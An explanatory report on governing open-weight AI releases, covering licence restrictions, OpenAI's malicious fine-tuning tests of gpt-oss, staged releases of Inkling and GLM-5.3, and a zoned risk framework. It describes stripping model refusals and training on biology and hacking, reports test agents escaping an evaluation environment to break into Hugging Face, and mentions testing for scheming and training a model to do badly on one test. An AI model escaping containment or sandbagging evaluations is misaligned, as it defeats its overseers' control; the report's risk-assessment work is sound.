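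*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, a study of Hugging Face from early 2024, ranks Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) second among all licence types on the site, although some of the most popular models did not use them. The study sorts the restrictions into 22 clauses. Almost every licence addressed discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Nearly all the restrictions prohibited a use without setting a test or threshold that someone could check.

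Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. DeepSeek published its R1 model under MIT in January 2025. The Japanese project LLM-jp chose Apache 2.0 for its latest models because, according to *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), people who intend to misuse a model may ignore the licence, while responsible users have to work within it. The project still holds that users have social and ethical responsibilities, but it does not make legal permission depend on them.

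### How often the restrictions survive

Restrictions reach later users only if each person who passes on a model also passes on its terms. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, analysed the declared licences of 908,449 related models on Hugging Face. In 8.05 percent of fine-tuning links, the new model's terms differed from its parent's, for example by changing from restrictive to permissive. Among adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour, 56.67 percent omitted the licence altogether. The fine-tuning figure includes models whose parents were already permissive, so restrictive terms may disappear more often than that.

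*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models, reports a drift from the Llama, Google Gemma and OpenRAIL licences towards more open ones. It attributes the drift to pressure for openness outweighing the fear of legal action.

Programmers drop most licence restrictions when they build a model into an application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, then examined the 87,639 in which all three had a recognisable licence. Licences written for machine learning, including Llama's and OpenRAIL, carried over from model to application in only 4.2 percent of cases. A permissive label replaced them in 77.9 percent. StarCoder, a code-writing model with an OpenRAIL licence, was used in 321 of these applications, and 314 of them dropped its terms. Permissive licences, by contrast,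 carried over from dataset to application in 95.1 percent of cases.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an earlier audit by the same team (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported a survival rate of 0.4 percent for machine-learning licences. The two samples differ, which may explain the gap.

These numbers describe labels, and a missing label is not always a breach. An application that fetches Llama from Hugging Face when it runs may never redistribute the weights, so its author might not have to give users a copy of the licence. The 2026 sample is also narrow, since only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. None of these studies measured whether anyone used a model in a forbidden way, but they do make it doubtful that an application's users will learn that any use is forbidden.

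### The open-source objection and the case for deterrence

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects use restrictions on principle. Under its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Llama does not meet this definition because of its forbidden purposes, its 700-million-user clause and its exclusion of Europeans. The EU's exemption for open models does not cover such licences either. Weights under an MIT licence can also fail the OSI's definition, which requires the training code and detailed information about the training data.

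Part of the objection is that a private company decides which purposes are acceptable, so a user with an unusual but harmless project has to ask for an exception or take a legal risk. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites the researcher Kevin Klyman's argument that bans on particular uses are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is illegitimate. A ban on making child abuse material easily meets these conditions. Meta's ban on running critical infrastructure is harder to defend, because a water company might use a model to find leaks.

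The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, takes a more graded approach in its Model Openness Framework. The lowest class requires the weights, the architecture and basic documentation. The middle class adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the training data and other material that scientists need to reproduce the model. Every component must have an open licence. The framework helps users spot inflated claims of openness, but it does not measure danger, so Alder could earn the highest class by publishing its virus-capable model with all its data and code.

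Defenders of use restrictions reply that a licence can deter companies even if it cannot stop criminals. A company can lose assets in a lawsuit, and its customers may check its legal position before signing a contract. Meta's exception for defence contractors offers some support for this view, because the permission was worth announcing only if American firms would otherwise have hesitated. The Chinese researchers, by contrast, had gone ahead without permission.

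The high rate of lost licences is evidence against the reply, but carelessness may explain much of it. In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype tool that could resolve 86.4 percent of the licence conflicts in applications by recommending a compatible licence. Companies already scan ordinary software for such conflicts, and they could do the same for models if comparable tools existed.

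Deterrence is most useful where the likely offender is a business, such as a lender that discriminates or a vendor of illegal surveillance. It would do little about the danger in Alder's case, because someone willing to make a dangerous virus already faces far heavier penalties than losing a licence. Alder would have to deal with that risk before publishing the weights.

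## Testing a model with its safeguards removed: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Meta's licence forbids users to remove Llama's safety training, but someone planning a biological attack would ignore it. OpenAI made the same assumption when it prepared gpt-oss. It released the model in two sizes on 5 August 2025, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Before the release, its researchers removed the larger model's refusals, trained it further in biology and hacking, and measured how capable it had become. In this kind of worst-case testing, the developer acts as an attacker would, while it can still decide to withhold the weights.

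### What refusals hide

Developers of open models have often estimated potential harm by reporting how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can modify.

One of OpenAI's biology tests shows that refusals can hide a model's abilities. The test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20 percent. The released gpt-oss had the knowledge to answer but scored zero because it refused. After OpenAI trained it to comply, it scored 62.5 percent, according to Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-written summary that tabulates the study's charts. The retraining nearly eliminated its refusals of unsafe requests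 without harming its performance on general science questions.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. The larger the model, the greater the dangerous ability this revealed. A refusal rate is therefore least informative for the largest models, which most need testing.

An attacker can remove a model's refusals and also train it to be better at a dangerous subject. People can make a model more dangerous by accident too, for instance when a company improves its general knowledge of biology for the company's own research. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it on dangerous subjects, a combination it called malicious fine-tuning, and did not release the resulting models.

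### The biology and hacking tests

For the biology tests, OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals, let it browse the web and gave it extra training in biology. It compared this model with its own closed model, o3, and with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted version.

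OpenAI ran three internal tests alongside the one with long written answers. The tacit knowledge test covers practical know-how that researchers seldom write down. In ProtocolQA, the model is given a description of a failed experiment and must correct the published laboratory procedure behind it. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that do not appear online, so the model cannot have memorised them. The scores below are percentages from Paper Notes, and the expert figures come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

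| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | o3 | Best open rival | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | about 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 36.4 |

In these figures o3 leads gpt-oss on every test. The text of the study puts gpt-oss one point ahead on tacit knowledge, but the model card lists o3 as the top scorer, and Zhang also has o3 ahead, by 1.2 points. A gap that small hardly matters, and the choice of expert baseline matters more. The experts score 80 percent on tacit knowledge if their most common answer to each question is counted. A single expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 percent, and every model scored higher than that.

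SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Unexpectedly, the version with only its refusals removed scored 42.2 on virology troubleshooting, higher than the 36.4 scored by the version with browsing and extra biology training. The test had only 101 questions, so the difference may be chance, but it suggests that the most heavily trained version is not always the most capable.

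The hacking tests used five simulated computer networks and "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. On the professional-level puzzles, the version trained for hacking scored 3 points lower than o3. No model broke into any of the networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and giving up too soon, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge.

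### Two thresholds

OpenAI used these results to judge whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach "High" capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. High is a level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

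OpenAI answered no to both. It had already judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not outperform o3 overall. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings were one factor in the decision to release the model.

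The first answer is only as reliable as the earlier judgment about o3. According to METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test about faulty laboratory procedures, so the judgment depended heavily on that one test. The threshold was also close. In July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

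OpenAI set no numerical threshold for the second question. Under the 3-point limit in the invented Alder case, gpt-oss would have passed two tests and failed the other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where it led the best open rival by 4.4 and 7.3 points. That result would be harsh, because OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rivals or let them browse in these tests, so their worst-case scores were probably higher and the lead of gpt-oss smaller. But OpenAI had to decide after seeing the scores whether 7 points counted as a significant advance.

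OpenAI never had to say which question took priority, because both answers supported release. If the fine-tuned model had reached High and Kimi K2 had already been just as capable, the comparison would have favoured release, since an attacker could download Kimi K2 instead. But the framework commits OpenAI to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from highly capable models, and refusals that brief training can remove would hardly qualify. Read literally, the policy would have required OpenAI to keep the weights private. Wallace and colleagues lean towards this position when they warn that a series of small advances could bring open models to High.

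If the model had stayed below High but been far ahead of every rival open model, the framework would not have required extra safeguards. OpenAI also had not published what it would do if a model failed the second test. It could therefore have released the model or held it back without breaking any stated rule.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing. OpenAI added them to the comparison and only then concluded that its model would not significantly advance the field. The same weights might have failed the comparison if OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier.

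### What the reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. It gave them an early draft of the study, details of the training data and results from an earlier trial on another model, o4-mini, then held a one-hour question session. SecureBio also ran its own tests on gpt-oss. Nobody outside the company repeated the fine-tuning. OpenAI later said that repeating it would have taken too many resources, so it asked outsiders to examine its methods and results instead.

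The reviewers made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. In response, OpenAI corrected an early version of ProtocolQA, which METR reports had overstated the models' performance, and tested all the models again. It also added training on faulty procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, and reported separately how often a model failed because it refused.

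OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons:

- Let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from the rest.
- Drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same warning signal.
- Measure how far open models could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI said that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the exercise would reveal little about real attacks.

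The third reply is fair within its limits, but it also implies that harmless questions cannot show how an attacker would combine an open model with a closed one.

METR's review was tightly limited. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

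METR's main unresolved complaint was about the threshold for High. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, including which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process" and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check many of the measurements behind the gpt-oss decision, but not whether the model reached the High threshold.

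### Which attacker

A worst case depends on the attacker's abilities and resources. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong machine learning skills, access to good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Most criminals would fall well short of this. The published description omits how long the attacker has, how many people are involved and whether they have a laboratory.

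Zhang's taxonomy shows such gaps by rating an attacker on six attributes, each with four or five levels that have observable limits. The levels for money, for example, range from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the $1 million to $10 million band. His two worked examples differ sharply from OpenAI's attacker.

The first is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months, with a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000. This person could not pay for the training that OpenAI carried out but could download a copy of the model after someone else had removed its refusals. For gpt-oss, that would have been almost as useful. With its refusals removed and web browsing added, the model scored 75.4 on tacit knowledge, and the extra biology training raised this by only 0.3 points. OpenAI's biology threshold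 describes novices, and this researcher is not one. Such people already have much of the knowledge that a quiz measures, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps them to plan, with trained biologists as participants.

Zhang's other example is a criminal group of five with between $50,000 and $1 million and at most a week. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional hacking puzzles. The group could make that many attempts if it were searching copied software for flaws on its own machines, but on a live network so many failures would probably get it detected.

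The test leaves out attackers who are better funded than those OpenAI assumed, as well as some people who mean no harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. A novice could then download a model with abilities that no novice could have created, and OpenAI's threat model would have covered neither the start-up nor the retrained model.

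OpenAI's tests scored the model working alone, whereas the High threshold, even for novices, depends on what a person can do with the model's help. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial that measured this help directly. Novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices using ordinary internet search. One of the models was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The trial does not prove that judgment wrong, because participants also had other models and answering questions is not laboratory work.

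Other companies are often vaguer about which attackers they have in mind. Zhang compared the safety policies of 12 developers as of April 2026 and found undefined terms such as "well-resourced". Major developers of open models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no description of attackers.

### How long the result lasts

OpenAI tried hard to find the model's limits, using its best internal training methods. It also tested three other ways to improve the hacking scores, and none added more than 4 points. Wallace and colleagues still list reasons they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small, they used simple software to connect the model to its tools, and they did not try restoring the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The model card describes the hacking scores as probable lower bounds.

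New methods can also make a model more capable after release than its worst-case test showed. The weights of gpt-oss do not change, but anyone can connect them to better software, which might reduce several of the weaknesses that held the model back in 2025, such as poor timing and clumsy tool use. Zhang cites AISI research in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text, which suggests that earlier tests with tight limits on text underestimated what models could do. A developer can repeat a worst-case test every year, but cannot undo the release if the result is worse.

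The 2025 scores are out of date as a guide to present risk. By July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open model was only months behind the best closed models in hacking. Even a new release that only matched the open models of 2026 could be far more dangerous than gpt-oss was.

OpenAI does not appear to have run the same test on a stronger general-purpose open model since. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, again in two sizes and under the Apache 2.0 licence. heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model* describes it as a specialised tool that companies can use to classify content under their own safety rules.

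Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. A developer that runs the test honestly would then have to withhold the weights or find a protection that survives fine-tuning. There was still little research on such protections when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) listed 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer.

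## Staged release: Inkling and GLM-5.3

A developer with a model that seems too dangerous to publish can widen access in steps, using what it learns at each step to decide on the next. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 by publishing larger and larger versions. In the newer form of staged release, the model stays the same while more people get access and can do more with it. Thinking Machines, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, described a series of such steps on 31 July 2026. Two weeks later, Z.ai began a staged release of GLM-5.3, which ended with a public download before the end of August.

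### What each step is for

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* makes release depend on the model and on how well the rest of society can defend itself. Defenders prepare for a capable model by working with one, but anyone who gets access for that purpose could also misuse it. The company therefore proposes giving access first to people it has vetted, in forms it can withdraw.

Defenders get access first, through an API, and use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and learn what attacks to expect. Thinking Machines points to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. This resembles responsible disclosure, the custom of privately telling a software's maker about a flaw and allowing time for a repair before publishing it. During this step the host can still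 filter requests, close an account or switch the model off, but it cannot take back knowledge of a flaw that a dishonest tester has already found.

Vetted defenders may then fine-tune the model on the company's servers. Thinking Machines runs such a service, called Tinker. Customers supply the data and write the training procedure, while the company keeps the weights. Defenders can use this kind of service to build protective tools. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Thinking Machines concedes that fine-tuning lets a user do more harm than an ordinary API does, but the company can still monitor how customers use the service and cut them off. A customer who loses access still has the data and training procedure, and could use them on another model.

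Vetted safety researchers would get access to the model's internals, which could lead to findings like those from earlier open models. Researchers studying those models found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request, and that safety training mostly shapes the first few words of a reply. Both findings help a developer predict how easily an attacker could remove the protections. Thinking Machines could end this access if the researchers work on its own machines, but if it sends them the weights, it takes the same risk that Meta took with the first LLaMA. It does not specify which arrangement it would use.

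Before publishing the weights, the company would offer the model to everyone through a monitored service. It could then see how people try to misuse the model while it can still read their prompts and withdraw the model. This evidence would be useful but incomplete, because a careful criminal may wait for the published weights, whose use the company can't monitor.

At each stage, Thinking Machines would choose "the most open option the evidence supports", so the sequence does not automatically end in publication. A model could stay behind an API for years, or become safe to publish once outside defences improve. Thinking Machines also wants the steps to move quickly, because defenders gain little from practising on a model that attackers no longer use.

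### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

The company does not report taking its own open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, through this sequence. It gave outside testers early access and then published the weights because it judged that the models added little to what people could already download.

Its internal tests had three parts. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and the models' behaviour when given tools. The third paired harmful prompts with innocent ones that looked similar, using text, images and audio in 17 languages. These pairs expose a model that seems safe only because it refuses anything that sounds alarming. In all three parts, the results were in line with those of other open models.

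Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break Thinking Machines' rules on acceptable behaviour. Handshake AI examined how it treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. Thinking Machines reports that none of them found a capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above the level of existing open models, and that those who assessed safeguards did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker.

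The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. This worst-case testing was milder than OpenAI's for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines describes removing the refusals but does not mention extra training in biology or hacking.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk". Its post gives no scores, no duration or cost for the fine-tuning and no definition of "material", so readers cannot tell how close the decision was. Besides the scores, Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its suitability for customisation or its general accessibility would make harmful skills easier to use. A model that is no more capable than its rivals could still be more dangerous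 if it runs on cheaper hardware or needs less expertise to use.

### Marginal risk

The case for Inkling rests on marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines this as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search.

To assess marginal risk, an analyst first describes a specific threat, then estimates how serious it would be without open models and what defences would exist against it. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open models add to the threat, assesses how easily society could defend itself against that addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same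 models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made the images easy to produce and good defences were lacking. Most of the earlier misuse studies they checked had skipped some of these steps.

The comparison means a developer need not withhold a model over information found in any library. It also gives a reason to publish weaker models after light testing, so a university can release a small model without a frontier laboratory's budget. Because the comparison includes defences, it draws attention to cases where outsiders could reduce the harm more cheaply than the developer.

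Its result depends heavily on the baseline. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open models. In the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a release with existing tools and proprietary models. A closed model is a lenient baseline because its host can monitor and ban users. An open model can therefore give criminals something they did not have, even if it is slightly less capable than a closed one.

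Even with the right baseline, marginal risk does not show whether the existing level of danger is tolerable. Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model adds no new dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline.

### Two weeks in August

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had published the weights of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at the time and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks.

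On Friday 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. Selected security partners would first use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That day Z.ai also published test scores and a website listing software flaws that its GLM models had helped to find. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told them he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified delaying open weights publicly on safety grounds.

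The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). They must have started well before the announcement, because the website already listed more than 2,400 flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that by 18 August the register showed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. One firm, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56 percent of the total.

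Tse and colleagues describe the order of release as vetted partners, then broader access and the API, then weights, but the first two steps overlapped. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported at launch that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan, which started at $18 a month, could already use the model. General API access came next, with the weights still due the following week, according to 0dev's *Zhipu AI Launches GLM-5.3 API and Announces Upcoming Open-Source Weights*.

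Z.ai treated a smaller model differently. People had been using it under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that on 27 August Z.ai identified the model as GLM-5.3-Flash and published its weights. Flash has 320 billion weights and an MIT licence.

The weights of the main model followed on the evening of 28 August. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said that the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced security skills, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. Z.ai did not include the results of that assessment in the accompanying model card, *GLM-5.3*. The card does give scores for hacking:

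| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws (percent) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench: building attacks (percent) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

Baptista and Chen attribute the figures in the last column to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations.

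GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3, the leading open model before its release, by 22 points on ExploitBench and completed almost twice as many attacks on ExploitGym. These results would have been uncomfortable for Z.ai if it had asked the question that Thinking Machines asked about Inkling, though they look modest compared with those of the best closed models.

Z.ai reached these scores by training GLM-5.2 further, without building a new base model. The company had rewarded the model for finding flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew faster than expected. Tests like the one on Inkling, which remove a model's refusals, measure the skills it already has but not what more training could add. More training doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score. Few attackers could match Z.ai's staff and equipment, but those who could had been able to download GLM-5.2 since June.

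### What the delay could achieve

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring run on a host's servers, so only the training came with the download. Once the weights were public, the trusted access programme could no longer keep the sensitive functions from unverified users either. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control over how people modified and used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, contrasts these temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

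The delay could still have given defenders a head start. But noze reports that 2,383 of the 2,436 flaws on Z.ai's register were still under embargo on 18 August, ten days before the weights were released. An embargoed flaw may already have a fix, so this number does not measure how many systems were exposed. Z.ai had promised to release the weights after it finished its own assessments and strengthened its safeguards. However, it did not make release depend on how many flaws the software makers had fixed, and it announced the approximate date before the assessments were complete.

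Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the two-week delay achieved. He finds the decision to delay more newsworthy, since Z.ai usually publishes quickly. He also doubts that the weights help attackers much, because even the most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes and anyone with suitable hardware could have paid for the API. He acknowledges, though, that a criminal's main gain from self-hosting would be that no provider could block them. Hugging Face has since counted about 410,000 downloads in one month.

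Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He could still be right even though OpenAI competes with Z.ai. The Batch contrasts his warning with a joint test of Kimi K3 by the American and British AI safety institutes in July. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. The result is reassuring about Kimi K3 but is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher on the same benchmark.

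Defenders can cite a case from July, when Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's test agents. The agents had escaped from the environment where OpenAI was evaluating them. The guardrails on American models blocked requests for help with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. A permanent ban on downloading such models would have removed that option.

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 includes one lasting condition. Cornelißen explains that a company selling access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause applies to the largest cloud companies, which already employ large security teams, but not to small hosts that may have nobody watching for abuse.

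### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Later in 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework for open-weight models as a companion to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had issued in July. The July framework sets red lines (unacceptable outcomes) and yellow lines (early signs that a developer should strengthen its precautions) for cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI. For models between the two lines, it relies on checking customers' identities, restricting what passes through the API and overseeing where the model runs. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of these, so Tse and colleagues adapted the framework for open releases.

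They ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment: where people will run the model, under what rules and with what oversight. For open weights this could be a hospital, a bank or a private computer in a country with no AI law.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm. People range from ordinary users with ready-made tools, through skilled developers and professional teams, to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. Accidents and flaws in the model count too.
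- Enabling capability: what the model makes possible. For open weights, developers should measure the most that a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning.
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb.

Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for open weights should be lower than for a hosted model, so a capability that is acceptable behind an API may be unacceptable in a download. A competent host can reduce the risk of a closed model by filtering requests and banning users. An open release reaches every kind of attacker at once, and the developer cannot exclude any of them. Estimates of the remaining risk are also less certain for open weights, because tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. Tse and colleagues also allow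 that a community that finds and reports threats could justify raising the threshold over time.

The argument is sound, but a developer who follows it could count the same danger twice. If the developer already assumes in testing that attackers have removed the refusals, that is not also a reason to lower the threshold. The lack of monitoring and the inability to recall the weights are still good reasons. So how far to lower the threshold depends on what the test already accounts for, and Tse and colleagues do not work this out.

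After the analysis, the developer places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have altered to cause harm. In the yellow zone, it restricts or stages the release, for example by hosting the model or giving access to vetted researchers. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only outside defences can help.

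Tse and colleagues want third-party audits and the most intensive evaluation for models that exceed the best closed models, standard evaluations for models that match them, and simpler checks for models well below them. GLM-5.3 shows how hard these tiers are to apply, because it was slightly ahead of the closed models at finding flaws but far behind them at exploiting the flaws it found.

The framework presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of staging in practice. It is unclear which zone the model was in by the end. Full publication belongs to the green zone, but a staged release in the yellow zone can also end with public weights. Either Z.ai had decided that even a maliciously altered GLM-5.3 was broadly acceptable, or it considered publication the last stage of a yellow-zone release. The example is also less persuasive because Z.ai employees helped write the framework, and Wagner,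 who had praised the delay to Reuters, gave feedback on it.

### Alder's model in the three zones

Alder's biology model, the hypothetical case from earlier, shows how much the framework leaves to the developer. After four weeks of fine-tuning, the model scored 58 percent on dangerous laboratory questions.

Alder starts with the deployment environment. It hopes hospitals and vaccine laboratories will use the model, but has to assume that people will also run it on private computers. Under threat source, it notes that a beginner could not carry out four weeks of expert fine-tuning, but a professional team could and might post the result online. Alder must therefore assume that beginners will have the stronger version, so it enters 58 percent under enabling capability. For societal resilience, suppose Alder learns that half of the companies that make DNA to order check what their customers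 are buying.

Suppose also that Alder would accept a score of up to 65 percent for a model on its own servers, where it can ban suspicious users. The framework calls for a lower limit for open weights, but three careful teams could all follow it and reach different decisions. One lowers the limit to 60, puts the model in the green zone and publishes the weights. Another lowers it to 50, puts the model in the yellow zone and keeps it on the company's servers for now, where vaccine researchers can use it. A third decides that any substantial help with a dangerous virus crosses a biological red line, and suspends the release.

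The second team could reconsider a year later if every DNA company had begun to check its orders. It would have to test again before publishing, because Tse and colleagues call for new tests whenever the form of release changes materially. The first team cannot move its published model back to yellow, even if someone finds a better training method that lifts the score to 75. It could still warn the DNA companies and ask hosting sites to remove copies.

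### Judgement or fixed numbers

Neither document specifies what result would justify moving to the next stage. Thinking Machines describes its post as "not a complete release standard" and says it does not specify what evidence each step needs, how to treat uncertainty, which changes should halt progress or how to measure whether society is ready. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions and say that thresholds for open weights should be lower, without saying by how much.

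One good reason to avoid fixed numbers is that the four dimensions have no common unit. Nobody knows how many points of laboratory skill a law on DNA orders would offset, so a formula that combined them would only hide someone's guess. Countries also differ in how well they can cope with an attack, so a single limit would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

The GLM-5.3 scores give a further reason. Suppose Z.ai had committed in June to a limit on CyberGym, a well-known hacking test. GLM-5.3 scored only 7 points higher than its predecessor on that test, but its score for building attacks more than doubled. If Z.ai had looked only at CyberGym, it could have missed the more dangerous change. A published limit also gives developers a target to stay just below, perhaps by training the model to do badly on that one test.

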